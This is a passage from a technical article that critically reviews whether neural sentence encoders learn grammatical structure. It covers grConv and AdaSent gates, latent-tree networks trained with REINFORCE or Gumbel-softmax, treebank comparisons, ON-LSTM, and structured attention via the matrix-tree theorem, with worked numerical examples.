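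But f isn't linear. If the left child contributes −2 to one number in the composed vector and the right child contributes 3, the rectifier gets 1 and returns 1. Separately, the left child would have produced 0 and the right child 3, for a total of 3. Each child is also already a mixture, and f acts on the whole mixture at once. So there is no correct way to credit the 0.6 to one tree, or even to divide it among the nine structures.

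Zhao and colleagues describe each unit as a "convex combination of all possible sub-structures", a weighted average whose weights are never negative and sum to 1. This description is exact for the copied parts, which make up only 0.4 of the top vector in the example, and loose for the rest. In *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), who believe grConv was the first model of its kind, call such soft structures ambiguous and hard to interpret. Their own network has to pick a single tree.

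### One displayed sentence

Cho and colleagues trained grConv to translate from English to French. (Their introduction gives the opposite direction, but the description of the data and all the sample translations are from English to French.) From 348 million words of training text, they kept only sentence pairs with at most 30 words in each language. They also kept only the 30,000 most frequent words of each language and replaced the rest with a marker for unknown words.

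Their evidence that the gates follow grammar is a picture of one sentence, "Obama is the President of the United States", showing every edge whose gate is above 0.1. They read from it that the network first merges "of the United States" with "is the President of", then combines the result with "Obama is" and the full stop. They call this order "well correlated with our intuition".

These groups overlap. "Of" belongs to both phrases in the first merge, and "is" appears in both "Obama is" and "is the President of". A constituent tree uses each word only once, so the merge order isn't a constituent tree. It looks more like the structures in the table that use "very" twice. "Of the United States" and the result of the first merge, "is the President of the United States", are real constituents, but "is the President of" and "Obama is" are not.

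A trivial tree also fits this sentence well. Leaving out the full stop and single words, an analysis in the style of the Penn Treebank has six constituents. A binary tree that splits off one word at a time from the left has seven groups, including five of the six constituents, and misses only "the President". Its F1 is 2 × 5 / (7 + 6), or 77%. An encoder that merged words from right to left, regardless of what they were, would therefore look quite grammatical on this sentence.

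The threshold of 0.1 makes the picture harder to interpret. Each edge shows a single gate, but a word's influence by copying depends on the product of the gates along its path. Counting the full stop, the sentence has nine tokens, so each word passes through eight units on its way to the top. If all eight gates on a path are 0.5, the picture shows an unbroken line, but the word reaches the top with a weight of only 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. A unit can also have all three edges above the threshold, for example with gates of 0.11, 0.3 and 0.59.

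An untrained pyramid would be a useful comparison. If its parameters are small, its gates will all be close to one third and every edge will pass the threshold. Any edges missing from the trained network's picture would then be a result of training. They could still reflect word frequency or position in the sentence, and a single example sentence isn't enough to distinguish these effects from grammar.

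The translation scores also add little to the case for grammar. Cho and colleagues compared grConv with a recurrent encoder, which reads the words in order and updates one vector as it goes, and with Moses, a phrase-based translation system that uses no neural network. The test set scores below are in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

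| Test sentences | grConv | Recurrent encoder | Moses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.97 | 13.92 | 33.30 |
| Without unknown words | 18.22 | 23.45 | 35.63 |
| 10 to 20 words | 17.50 | 20.99 | 32.00 |
| 10 to 20 words, without unknown words | 22.94 | 27.03 | 35.40 |

The recurrent encoder builds no pyramid and beats grConv in every row. This doesn't prove that the gates are useless, because grConv received far fewer parameter updates. In about 110 hours of training each, grConv received 296,144 and the recurrent encoder received 846,322, and neither had converged. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result. It might also change the gates, since the picture shows a network that was still learning.

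GrConv's top translation of the displayed sentence is correct ("Obama est le Président des États-Unis"), but the network often lost the meaning of long sentences. For example, it turned a sentence about access to licensed marijuana near schools into one about firms with access to thousands of centres for fishing, water or research. The gates for that sentence would have been a much harder test of whether the network groups words grammatically.

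The paper's abstract claims that grConv "learns a grammatical structure of a sentence automatically". The body is more cautious and leaves further investigation of the structure to future research. A proper test would first require a rule for converting the gates into trees that use every word once.

### Grouping and governors

Even perfect grouping would not show which word depends on which. If the unit for "very good" has a composition gate of 1, the two words form a phrase, but nothing marks "good" as the governor of "very". The matrices W_L and W_R distinguish the two children only by position, so the left child gets W_L whether it is an adverb before an adjective or a verb before its object.

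Copying is a better candidate. In a dependency tree, other words link to a phrase through its governor. If the unit for "the cat" copies "cat", the units above receive only the vector for "cat", so it is reasonable to make "cat" the governor of "the". This is also the correct analysis.

Zhao and colleagues use "the cat" to explain what they hope the gates will do. "The" has no direct meaning, so "cat" can express the whole phrase, whereas "not happy" needs a composition of both words. In Universal Dependencies "not" depends on "happy", but a composition gate doesn't indicate that direction. If the gates behave as hoped, one can read a governor for an article but not for a negation, even though negations matter far more to sentiment.

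A network may also copy the child that is most useful for its task, which need not be the governor. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, describe a network that follows a parse tree and has a separate gate for each child. They suggest, without measuring it, that the network can learn to emphasise "semantic heads", roughly the governors that carry the meaning, when the task is to score how closely two sentences are related, and to preserve "sentiment-rich children" when the task is to classify sentiment. In "good film", for example, the governor is "film", but a sentiment network would probably copy "good", and reading the copied word as the governor would reverse the dependency.

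There is another possible reason for copying, which has to do with training. Zhao and colleagues work out how the slope of the error passes from a unit to its left child. Leaving aside the effect that runs through the gates themselves, the factor is

∂hⱼᵗ/∂hⱼᵗ⁻¹ = ω_l I + ω_c diag(f′) W_L

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and diag(f′) contains the slopes of f. In a sentence of 20 words, the slope passes through 19 such factors to reach a word. It can shrink towards zero if the gates mostly compose, because the second term dominates, but the first term passes it down almost intact if they mostly copy. Zhao and colleagues present this as an advantage of the design. However, words behind copying gates may also get a stronger training signal, so the gates could learn to copy for reasons that have little to do with governors.

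In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) measured how well this kind of reading works in a network trained on the annotated trees of the Penn Treebank instead of on sentiment labels or translations. When the network completes a phrase, it gives each part a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Kuncoro and colleagues took the part with the largest weight as the one that contains the governor. They applied this rule throughout the annotated trees of the test set and compared the governors it chose with those chosen by two sets of hand-written rules.

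The unlabelled attachment score was 49.8% against one set of rules and 40.4% against the other. These trees already had the right groups, so every error came from the choice of governor. In "the final hour", the weights were 0.0, 0.18 and 0.81, which correctly favours "hour". But in a verb phrase made up of "handle" and a noun phrase, the verb got 0.09 and the noun phrase 0.91, whereas the hand-written rules always choose the verb. As a result, about 90% of the links were wrong when the dependent was a verb, compared with 30% when it was a determiner such as "the". Without the score of a simple rule, such as always choosing the last part, it is hard to say how good 49.8% is. But grConv would also have to find the groups, and it was given no annotated trees.

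### Level weights in AdaSent

Zhao and colleagues brought the gates to sentiment in a network called AdaSent. GrConv passes only its top vector on. AdaSent keeps the pyramid but uses every level. It pools all the units on a level into one vector, by taking either their average or their largest values, so that level 1 summarises the single words, level 2 the pairs, and so on. A classifier makes a prediction from each of these vectors, and a second set of gates gives each level a weight γₜ, with all the weights summing to 1:

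p(class) = Σₜ γₜ pₜ(class)

Here pₜ is the prediction from level t. GrConv is the special case in which the top level has a weight of 1.

The level weights determine how much the merging gates affect the prediction. Suppose that for "not very good" the single words give a probability of 0.7 for "positive", the pairs give 0.5 and the full phrase gives 0.1. With level weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is 0.14 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.34, so the prediction is negative. With the same merging gates but level weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.49 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.60, so the prediction is positive.

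Zhao and colleagues display the level weights for ten 12-word sentences, two from each of five datasets. The weights differ from sentence to sentence and from dataset to dataset. The paper also shows one further sentence in more detail, from a film review that begins "If the movie were all comedy it might work better". For this sentence the higher levels predict the wrong class, but level 1 has the largest weight and the final prediction is correct. No merging gate has acted at level 1, so in this one detailed example the network got the right answer mainly from individual words rather than from the phrases composed at higher levels.

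The level weights come closer than the merging gates to measuring what the network uses, because they multiply the predictions directly. A high weight on level 2 would mean that pairs of words mattered, but it wouldn't show whether a particular pair such as "not good" did, because pooling mixes all the pairs together.

AdaSent was clearly more accurate than grConv. Zhao and colleagues trained each network ten times per dataset, with different settings and random starting parameters. The table gives the average accuracies in per cent, and those of a classifier that pools the word vectors and ignores their order.

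| Task | Pooled words | grConv | AdaSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 72.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 71.9 | 71.5 | 83.6 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.6 | 86.5 | 92.2 |
| Short opinion phrases | 84.0 | 82.0 | 90.4 |
| Types of question | 85.2 | 82.0 | 91.1 |

GrConv scores lower than the pooled words on all five tasks, though on film and product reviews the gap is well within the variation between runs (grConv's standard deviation was 2.1 points on film reviews and 4.2 on product reviews). In the main results, which are higher throughout, grConv scores higher than the pooled words on product reviews (81.3% against 79.9%) and questions (88.4% against 87.3%), and lower on the other three tasks. In both sets of results, the merged vector at the top of the pyramid is hardly better for classification than a bag of words.

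Zhao and colleagues attribute AdaSent's lead to the intermediate levels, which seems right, since grConv has the same merging gates. It is less clear how much those gates contribute to AdaSent, because the comparison does not include a pyramid with pooled levels and fixed gates, say one third each.

A gated network on a fixed tree offers some indirect evidence. *Sentence Modeling with Gated Recursive Neural Network* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) replaced the pyramid with a balanced binary tree, partly because the number of units in a pyramid grows with the square of the sentence length. The tree pairs the words from left to right, then pairs the pairs, and fills any empty places at the end with zeros. It divides "I cannot agree with you more" into "I cannot", "agree with" and "you more", none of which is a constituent. The gates can still copy either child or compose the two, but they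 can't change which words are paired first.

This network classified questions with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.4% in AdaSent's main results, a difference of seven questions out of 500. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank it reached 85.5% with two classes and 47.5% with five, 0.1 and 1.8 points higher than the recursive network that Socher and colleagues ran along a parser's trees. The networks also differ in their gates and word vectors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trees. But a sentiment network that merges words in an order that ignores grammar can evidently match one that follows a parser.

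## Trees chosen by networks that are trained only on the task

The gates in Cho and colleagues' translation encoder blend many structures for the same sentence, so they don't provide a single tree to compare with a treebank. Some later networks must build one binary tree per sentence and combine the words in that order. The tree is called latent because the network builds it without being shown annotated trees. Because the tree is explicit, its F1 against an annotator's or a parser's trees is easy to calculate. The tree groups words without marking which word governs which, so the comparison is with constituents, not dependencies.

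Two trivial trees matter a lot in these comparisons. A left-branching tree joins the first two words and then adds one word at a time, so "not very good" becomes ((not very) good). A right-branching tree does the same from the end of the sentence, which gives (not (very good)).

### How the error reaches a tree decision

Gradient descent needs a slope, but a choice between two trees doesn't have one, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves the choice unchanged and occasionally flips it. There are two common ways around this problem.

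In *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning*, Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues (2016) treat the tree as a series of actions that earn a reward. Their network reads from left to right and keeps a stack of words and phrases. A "shift" puts the next word on the stack, and a "reduce" replaces the top two items with a single vector for the phrase they form. A sentence of N words takes N shifts and N − 1 reduces, and each valid sequence builds exactly one binary tree. For "not very good", the first two actions must be shifts. The only choice is the third action, where a reduce joins "not very" and a shift leads to joining "very good" first.

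A small policy network computes the probability of each action from the top two items on the stack and the next word. During training, the actions are random draws from these probabilities. The reward R is the log-probability of the right label, which is the task's error with its sign reversed. An algorithm called REINFORCE then changes the policy network's parameters W:

W ← W + η · R · Σₜ ∂ log π(aₜ)/∂W

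Here π(aₜ) is the probability of the action at step t, and η is the step size. In practice, subtracting a running average of past rewards from R helps. Suppose that the third action for "not very good" is a reduce with probability 0.6. Reducing gives the "not very" tree, which assigns the right label a probability of 0.3, while shifting gives the "very good" tree, which assigns it 0.7. The rewards are −1.20 and −0.36, and their expected value is −0.87. Subtracting that average leaves −0.34 for the "not very" tree and +0.51 for the "very good" tree, so "shift" becomes more likely whichever tree the network samples.

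Longer sentences are harder because all the actions that build a tree share one reward. A 20-word sentence takes 39 actions, and if the tree is bad, training makes the good actions less likely along with the bad ones. These mistakes cancel out over many samples, but training is slow. Yogatama and colleagues needed three to four days on their largest datasets.

Choi and colleagues give each merge decision its own gradient. At every step, their network combines each pair of neighbours into a candidate phrase and scores it by taking the dot product of its vector and a learned vector q. The chosen candidate replaces its two parts, so a sentence of N words becomes a complete tree after N − 1 steps. At test time, the network picks the candidate with the highest score. During training, it first adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score, which is equivalent to sampling a candidate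 from the softmax probabilities.

For "not very good", suppose the scores are 1 for "not very" and 2 for "very good". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If the noise added to the scores is 2.25 and −0.19, the totals are 3.25 and 1.81, so the network picks "not very" this time. Softmax of these totals gives 0.81 and 0.19. The network rounds them to 1 and 0 to build the tree, but uses 0.81 and 0.19 to calculate the slopes, as if it had mixed the two candidates. This is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. The slopes show whether a little more weight on "very good" would have lowered the error, even though that phrase isn't in the tree.

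The slopes are calculated for a mixture that the network never computed, so they are biased. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this but find the method works well in practice. It is also fast. A small version of their network took 0.6 hours to train on a task for which Yogatama and colleagues reported 72 to 96 hours.

### Sentiment accuracy and the first example trees

Yogatama and colleagues tested several ways of ordering the merges on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using networks with the same number of parameters.

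| Order in which the network combines the words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Right to left | 83.9 |
| Left to right | 84.7 |
| A parser's trees | 85.3 |
| Learned, with early rewards for copying the parser | 86.1 |
| Learned from the task alone | 86.5 |

The learned trees scored 1.2 points higher than the parser's, a difference of about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences. Each score is from the best of three runs, chosen on separate data, so chance may account for some of the gap. The network that learned its trees also got some indirect information about grammar from the treebank's labelled phrases, as did Kalchbrenner and colleagues' convolutional network.

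The learned trees had an F1 of 40.5 against the Stanford parser's output on the sentiment test set. This score is hard to judge because the paper doesn't make clear what its two comparison figures measure, 38.6 for left-branching trees and 13.0 for right-branching trees. They may be the scores of purely left-branching and right-branching trees against the parser, in which case the learned trees barely beat the left-branching ones. But English parse trees usually resemble right-branching trees more than left-branching ones, so it seems more likely that the figures measure how much the learned trees overlap with each type, which would leave the 40.5 without a baseline. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, also read the corresponding figures for another dataset as measures of overlap.

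Some of the example trees contain real constituents such as "a boy" and "is frowning", while others group words that don't form a constituent, such as "outside a" or "playing frisbee in". Yogatama and colleagues say they handpicked the good examples.

Choi and colleagues reached 90.7% on the same sentiment task, compared with published results of 88.0% and 89.4% for similar networks that followed parse trees. They suggest that trees learned for a task may encode sentences better than grammatical trees do. But their network also reads the sentence from left to right before it merges any words, so each word's vector contains information about the words before it. They didn't run the same network on a parser's trees, so the gain could come from this first pass or from other differences in training.

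Choi and colleagues also show that networks trained on different tasks can build different trees for the same words. For a sentence containing "i love this very much", the sentiment network groups "this very much" first, while a network trained on textual entailment groups "i love this". They take such differences as a sign that each network has learned a structure suited to its task. Neither group is a constituent in a standard analysis, where "very much" is a unit and "this" is the object of "love". Two networks could also differ this way because they started from different random parameters, so the comparison needs several runs for each task.

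### Treebank scores and agreement between runs

Williams and colleagues made that comparison between runs for both kinds of network, but trained them on textual entailment instead of sentiment. In textual entailment, the network must classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used almost a million training pairs and trained each network five times, with different starting parameters and settings.

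They measured F1 on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. They also measured how well the trees from different runs agreed, by averaging the F1 between every pair of runs. Agreement helps in interpreting a low treebank score, because the network might have found a useful grammar that linguists don't use. If it had, the same grammar should reappear when someone trains the network again.

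| Source of the trees | F1 on the treebank | Agreement between runs (F1) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel network | 19.0 | 49.9 | 69.5 |
| Same way of combining words, but trained to copy a parser | 54.3 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.2 | 92.7 | 67.3 |
| Random trees | 21.3 | 32.6 | 68.0 |
| Balanced trees | 21.3 | 100.0 | 68.2 |

The treebank score and the agreement come from different sentences, so each column has its own random baseline. The accuracies are from the best of the five runs.

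The Gumbel network's trees match the treebank slightly less well than random trees do. The result is similar on the entailment sentences themselves, where the network scores 23.7 against the Stanford parser's trees and random trees score 27.0, so the newspaper text does not explain it. The network also finds fewer of the most common constituents in the treebank, with 18.8% of noun phrases compared with 22.3% for random trees, and 9.9% of prepositional phrases compared with 16.0%.

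The Gumbel network's runs have an agreement of 49.9, well above chance, so their trees share some patterns. But they agree much less than the networks that learned from a parser, even though those also varied in their settings and starting parameters. The Gumbel network is therefore unlikely to have learned a stable grammar of its own.

High agreement between runs isn't enough either. The reinforcement network produces almost the same trees in every run because nearly all of them are left-branching chains, with an F1 of 95.0 against purely left-branching trees. The policy network can produce such a chain by reducing whenever it can, regardless of the words, so training only has to make the constant that favours "reduce" large. The resulting network roughly reads from left to right. Williams and colleagues could tune the settings to get more varied trees like those of Yogatama and colleagues,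 but in their main experiments they tuned only for accuracy.

On this task, a network can do almost equally well with almost any tree. Surprisingly, the Gumbel network beat its parser-trained counterpart by 1.4 points, even though its trees look no more grammatical than random ones. It scored 69.5%, slightly above the 69.1% of an ordinary network that reads from left to right and builds no tree. When Williams and colleagues supplied ready-made trees instead, accuracy was 68.2% with the parser's trees, 68.2% with balanced trees and 68.0% with random trees.

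All these networks first run a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector contains context before the merging starts. Without this step, the parser's trees scored 67.6%, ahead of balanced trees at 66.5% and random trees at 66.2%. Grammatical grouping may help when the tree is the only way for words to influence one another. The Gumbel network no longer led without this step, scoring 67.5% against 67.8% for its parser-trained counterpart.

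### Shallow trees and negation

The Gumbel runs resemble each other mostly in the shape of their trees. The average word is 4.1 merges from the top, close to 3.9 in a balanced tree and well below 5.7 in the Stanford parser's trees. During training, the network gives almost no probability to merges that would make the tree unnecessarily deep and spreads the rest fairly evenly over the other merges. It seems to have learned to keep the tree shallow but not much about which shallow tree to build, which would explain why the runs agree only partly.

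The network also joins the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, compared with about 50% in random and balanced trees. This grouping is right for a sentence that begins "The cat" but wrong for one that begins "Kings frequently". The network joins the last two words about as often, even though the last one is usually a full stop. In the middle of sentences, it produces groups such as "discussed the", which separates an article from its noun.

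Its treatment of negation is more promising. The network pairs words like "not" and "no" with the next word about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for random trees. Some versions without the recurrent network underneath do so more than 90% of the time. Balanced trees, a fairer baseline for such a shallow network, make the same pairing 50% of the time, so shape alone may account for about half of the network's lead over random trees.

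Pairing a negation with its neighbour works for "The film was not good", where "not" depends on "good", but fails for "not very good", where "not" should combine with the whole phrase "very good". In an example from Williams and colleagues, the network builds the reasonable group "not at all" but first joins "not" to "at". The rule is useful and looks grammatical, but it seems to depend more on word order than on what "not" modifies.

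Negation can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so a network does better on the task if it handles negation consistently. Negation can also reverse the sentiment of a sentence, so a sentiment network might well learn the same pairing, but Williams and colleagues' experiments can't confirm that.

### Parse trees and trivial trees on sentiment and translation

If random trees work about as well as a parser's on entailment, grammatical trees may not be what helps on other tasks either. Li, Luong and colleagues (2015), in *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, had already compared networks that follow parse trees with networks that read the words in sequence, and found that the trees helped little on sentiment. With an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory), accuracy on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank was 86.7% both for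 the network that used parse trees and for one that read the words in both directions. With five classes, the parse-tree network was slightly more accurate, at 50.4% compared with 49.8%.

Even that lead may come largely from dividing up long sentences. Li and colleagues built a third network that splits a sentence at punctuation marks, reads each part separately and combines the parts. It needs no parser and scored 86.9% with two classes and 50.7% with five. In "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot", splitting at the comma shortens the path from the error back to "simple" from 12 steps to 7, so there are fewer steps at which the gradient can shrink.

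On another set of film-review sentences, with labels only for whole sentences, the parse-tree network did worse than the one that read in both directions (77.4% against 79.0%). Li and colleagues suggest that a single label may not be enough to train merges deep inside a tree. This matters for latent trees because the network has to learn from that label which words to merge as well as how to merge them.

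Parse trees did help with identifying the relation between two nouns, such as "apartment" and "kitchen" in "My apartment has a pretty large kitchen". The LSTM that followed the tree scored 76.7%, and the one that read in both directions scored 75.2%. A parse tree can connect distant words in fewer steps. Li and colleagues predicted that syntax might also help translation between languages with very different word orders, such as Chinese and English.

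Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested that prediction on ten tasks, including two on sentiment. They changed only the tree in the encoder. For sentiment they used single-sentence Amazon reviews, which have no phrase labels that would reveal the constituents. For translation from English to Chinese, the decoder received one vector for the whole sentence. In the results below, a bidirectional LSTM processes the words before the tree combines them, and each figure is an average over five runs.

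| Encoder | Reviews, two classes (%) | Reviews, five classes (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser's trees | 88.0 | 49.6 | 22.2 |
| Gumbel trees | 88.1 | 49.7 | 22.3 |
| Balanced trees | 87.8 | 49.7 | 22.3 |
| Left-branching trees | 87.6 | 48.9 | 21.6 |
| Right-branching trees | 87.9 | 49.4 | 23.1 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, no tree | 87.8 | 49.2 | 21.3 |

The choice of tree hardly matters for sentiment. In two-class classification, the parser's trees and balanced trees differ by 0.2 points, or about 32 of 16,000 test sentences. The choice matters more for translation, but the best tree is a right-branching chain, which does not depend on grammar. Li and colleagues' prediction therefore fails in this setting, although a translation network that can refer back to individual source words might behave differently.

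The LSTM under the tree affects translation more than the tree itself does. Without the LSTM, the parser's trees score 19.1 BLEU, 3.1 points lower than with it, while balanced trees score 19.0 and right-branching trees 19.7. So unlike in the entailment experiments, removing the context from the word vectors doesn't give the parser's trees an advantage over both trivial ones.

The noun-relation result also looks weaker in this comparison. Shi and colleagues used the same data as Li and colleagues, but grouped the relations into fewer classes and gave the network the whole sentence instead of only the path between the two nouns. The parser's trees scored 68.6%, compared with 67.4% for the bidirectional LSTM. Balanced trees, which ignore grammar, scored 69.6%, so a tree didn't need to be grammatical to help.

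Shi and colleagues stress that they are not claiming parse trees are useless. They point to other work in which sentence encoders learned some syntax without trees, so an explicit parse might add little. But their results show that, contrary to a common inference, a latent tree network's high accuracy on sentiment or translation isn't evidence that its trees are grammatical.

### Why trivial trees work

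Shi and colleagues base their explanation on the distance between each word and the final sentence vector. In a right-branching tree over 34 words, about the average sentence length in their translation data, the first word is one merge from that vector and the last is 33 merges away. A left-branching tree reverses this. In a balanced tree, every word is five or six merges away.

A decoder writes its translation from left to right, and a mistake at the start can spoil what follows. Shi and colleagues argue that right-branching trees help by keeping the first source words close to the sentence vector. To check this, they measured how strongly the sentence vector s responds to small changes in a word's vector w:

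J(s, w) = Σᵢⱼ |∂sᵢ/∂wⱼ|

In the example sentences, the encoders with right-branching and balanced trees responded most to the first words. The left-branching and bidirectional encoders also responded strongly to the last words. The pattern was stable, with average correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between runs of the same encoder, but some of this agreement is expected because each encoder used the same fixed tree in every run. The measure shows how much the sentence vector depends on a word, but not how much the translation does.

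Balanced trees don't favour either end of the sentence. Shi and colleagues think these trees work because information from every word passes through only a few merges. They tested this by building random trees that, at each split, divide the words in half with probability ρ and otherwise separate only the last word. The trees are left-branching at ρ = 0 and balanced at ρ = 1. As ρ rose, the trees became shallower and scores generally improved on noun relations, translation and reproducing the input.

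For translation, this test mixes two effects, because raising ρ both makes the tree shallower and brings the first words closer to the top than in a left-branching tree. Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage of right-branching trees to the second effect. Starting from right-branching trees and making them more balanced would separate the two. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because right-branching trees are as deep as left-branching ones and still produce the best translations.

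Another experiment fits the idea that distance matters. Shi and colleagues replaced the top vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the tree, using learned attention weights. This gives every word a short path to the sentence vector, whichever tree the network uses. Accuracy on noun relations rose and converged to between 72.1% and 72.5% for all four kinds of tree and for the LSTM without one. Translation scores also converged, to between 21.2 and 21.6 BLEU, but for most of the trees this was a drop.

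The same explanation fits the entailment results, where the Gumbel network could build any binary tree and built shallow ones. Williams and colleagues also suggest that shallow trees may be easier to learn from because words pass through fewer layers. Neither group ran the depth test on sentiment, where the differences between trees may be too small to explain.

### Better training and other objectives

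Despite these failures, a network might still be able to learn grammatical trees without annotation. The networks that copied a parser scored 53 to 54 F1 on the Penn Treebank, so at least the shift-reduce design can produce fairly grammatical trees. The task may not reward such trees enough, or the training method may not find them. Williams and colleagues think progress will require both better ways to search for trees and networks that make better use of them.

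To give the search a better starting point, Yogatama and colleagues trained a version that received extra rewards for copying a parser during the first few passes through the data, and then learned from the task alone. It beat the version without this help at judging how closely two sentences were related and at predicting the words of the next sentence, but was slightly worse on sentiment (86.1% against 86.5%). Yogatama and colleagues don't give a treebank score for these trees, so it is unclear how grammatical the trees remained once the extra rewards stopped.

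Changing the task has produced clearer results. *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (Zhang, 2020) studied ON-LSTM, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. An LSTM stores information in a vector of numbers, and before each new word a forget gate determines how much of each number to keep. In ON-LSTM, the numbers have a fixed order, and the gate values never decrease from the first to the last because they are running totals of softmax outputs. For example, outputs of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 give gate values of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, so the network erases most of the first number, a little of the second and none of the third.

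The gate erases less toward the end of the vector, so information that has to last longer tends to move there. If the network erases a lot before a word, a large phrase has probably just ended. To get a tree, the parsing algorithm splits the sentence where the erasing reaches furthest along the vector, and then splits each part in the same way. The network doesn't use this tree to combine words.

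Zhang trained ON-LSTM five times on Wall Street Journal text, without using the corpus's trees. Trees from the second of its three layers averaged 46.4 F1 on the test set, compared with 20.3 for random trees. Agreement between the runs was 65.7 F1, compared with 24.8 for random trees. ON-LSTM passes both tests that the Gumbel network failed. The choice of layer matters, however, since the first layer scored only 23.4 and the third 31.7.

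The errors also follow a pattern. The network finds 55.5% of verb phrases but only 20.8% of subordinate clauses, because it tends to make a large split before any verb. In "before prices stabilize", it separates "stabilize" from the first two words. In a sample of 30 subordinate clauses, the highest split came before the verb 67% to 90% of the time, depending on which of the five runs was tested. Zhang suspects this comes from predicting the next word, since "before" doesn't settle whether a clause will follow, whereas a verb reliably marks the start of a verb phrase.

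Random trees are a weak baseline for English. In Williams and colleagues' entailment data, the parser-trained networks' trees scored 36 to 37 F1 against right-branching trees, so a right-branching chain would probably come much closer to ON-LSTM's score than random trees do. Consistency is also less impressive if much of it comes from splitting before verbs, though that rule is at least based on grammar.

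The improvement cannot all be credited to language modelling, because ON-LSTM also differs from the Gumbel network in its design and training text. Its ordered gates encourage a nested structure from the start. It was trained on the same kind of newspaper text as the test set, while the Gumbel network was trained on entailment pairs. Training ON-LSTM on sentiment labels or translations, and then reading its gates in the same way, would test more directly how much the task matters.

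## Attention that is constrained to form a dependency tree

The latent trees of the previous section group words without marking governors. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) describes a layer that also assigns governors. In ordinary self-attention, the network normalises each word's weights separately, so two words can each place most of their weight on the other. Structured attention instead sets each weight to the probability that a link belongs to a dependency tree over the whole sentence. Each word then receives the average of its possible governors' vectors, weighted by these probabilities.

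The network still learns from the task alone. Every step from the link scores to the probabilities is differentiable, so the network can learn the scores by ordinary gradient descent, without the sampling or biased gradient estimates that latent tree networks need.

### From link scores to link probabilities

The network scores every possible link and raises e to each score to get a positive weight. A tree's weight is the product of its links' weights, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all trees. A link's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the trees that contain it.

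Take the two words "not good", and suppose that "good" has a weight of 4 as the governor of "not", while "not" has a weight of 2 as the governor of "good". Each word can also be the root, with a weight of 1 for "not" and 3 for "good". (All the weights are invented.) If each word chooses separately, there are four combinations:

| "not" | "good" | Combined weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| depends on "good" | is the root | 4 × 3 = 12 | tree |
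| is the root | depends on "not" | 1 × 2 = 2 | tree |
| depends on "good" | depends on "not" | 4 × 2 = 8 | loop |
| is the root | is the root | 1 × 3 = 3 | two roots |

With separate normalisation, "not" depends on "good" with probability 4/5 (0.8), and "good" depends on "not" with probability 2/5 (0.4). The tree constraint rules out the last two rows, which leaves a total of 14, so the probabilities become 12/14 (0.86) and 2/14 (0.14). Raising the probability that "not" depends on "good" now also lowers the probability of the reverse link.

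Listing every possible tree quickly becomes impractical as sentences get longer. If links may cross, a sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻¹ trees, which is a billion for ten words. Koo, Globerson and colleagues (2007), in *Structured Prediction Models via the Matrix-Tree Theorem*, adapted a theorem of Kirchhoff's to compute the total over all trees without listing them. The calculation has four steps.

1. Write A_ij for the weight of word i as the governor of word j. Build the Laplacian matrix L, whose diagonal entry for word j is the sum of A_ij over all the other words i. Every other entry is −A_ij.
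2. Replace the first row of L with the root weights to get a new matrix L̂.
3. Calculate the determinant of L̂, which equals the total weight of all trees with one root.
4. Invert L̂. The probability that word i governs word j is A_ij([L̂⁻¹]_jj − [L̂⁻¹]_ji), leaving out the first term in the brackets if j is word 1 and the second if i is word 1.

With "not" as word 1 and "good" as word 2, the matrices are:

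L = [4, −2; −4, 2]  L̂ = [1, 3; −4, 2]

The semicolons separate rows. The determinant of L is 4 × 2 − 2 × 4 = 0, because two words without a root can only form a loop. The determinant of L̂ is 1 × 2 − 3 × (−4) = 14, the same total as in the table. The inverse of L̂ is [2, −3; 4, 1] divided by 14. For "good" as the governor of "not", i is 2 and j is 1, so only the second term remains, which gives a probability of 4 × 3/14 = 12/14. For the reverse link, only the first term remains, which gives 2 × 1/14 = 2/14.

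The inverse appears because a link's probability is the derivative of the log of the total tree weight with respect to that link's score. The total weight is a determinant, and the derivative of a determinant's log is computed from the inverse matrix. Raising the score of a link that occurs in most of the high-weight trees increases the total a lot, so that link has a high probability.

Kim and colleagues instead used the inside-outside algorithm, which sums only over trees without crossing links. Both this algorithm and matrix inversion take time that grows with the cube of the sentence length, but graphics processors handle matrix inversion much better. In *Learning Structured Text Representations* (Liu and Lapata, 2017), a network with the inside-outside algorithm took 0.038 seconds per example on average, and one with matrix inversion took 0.0045.

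Like the maximum spanning tree algorithm, the calculation works with any scores, even those from an untrained network, so the constraint ensures that the links form trees but not that the trees are grammatically correct. The network uses the probability of each link, summed over all possible trees, and never selects a single tree. Researchers who want one usually extract a maximum spanning tree after training.

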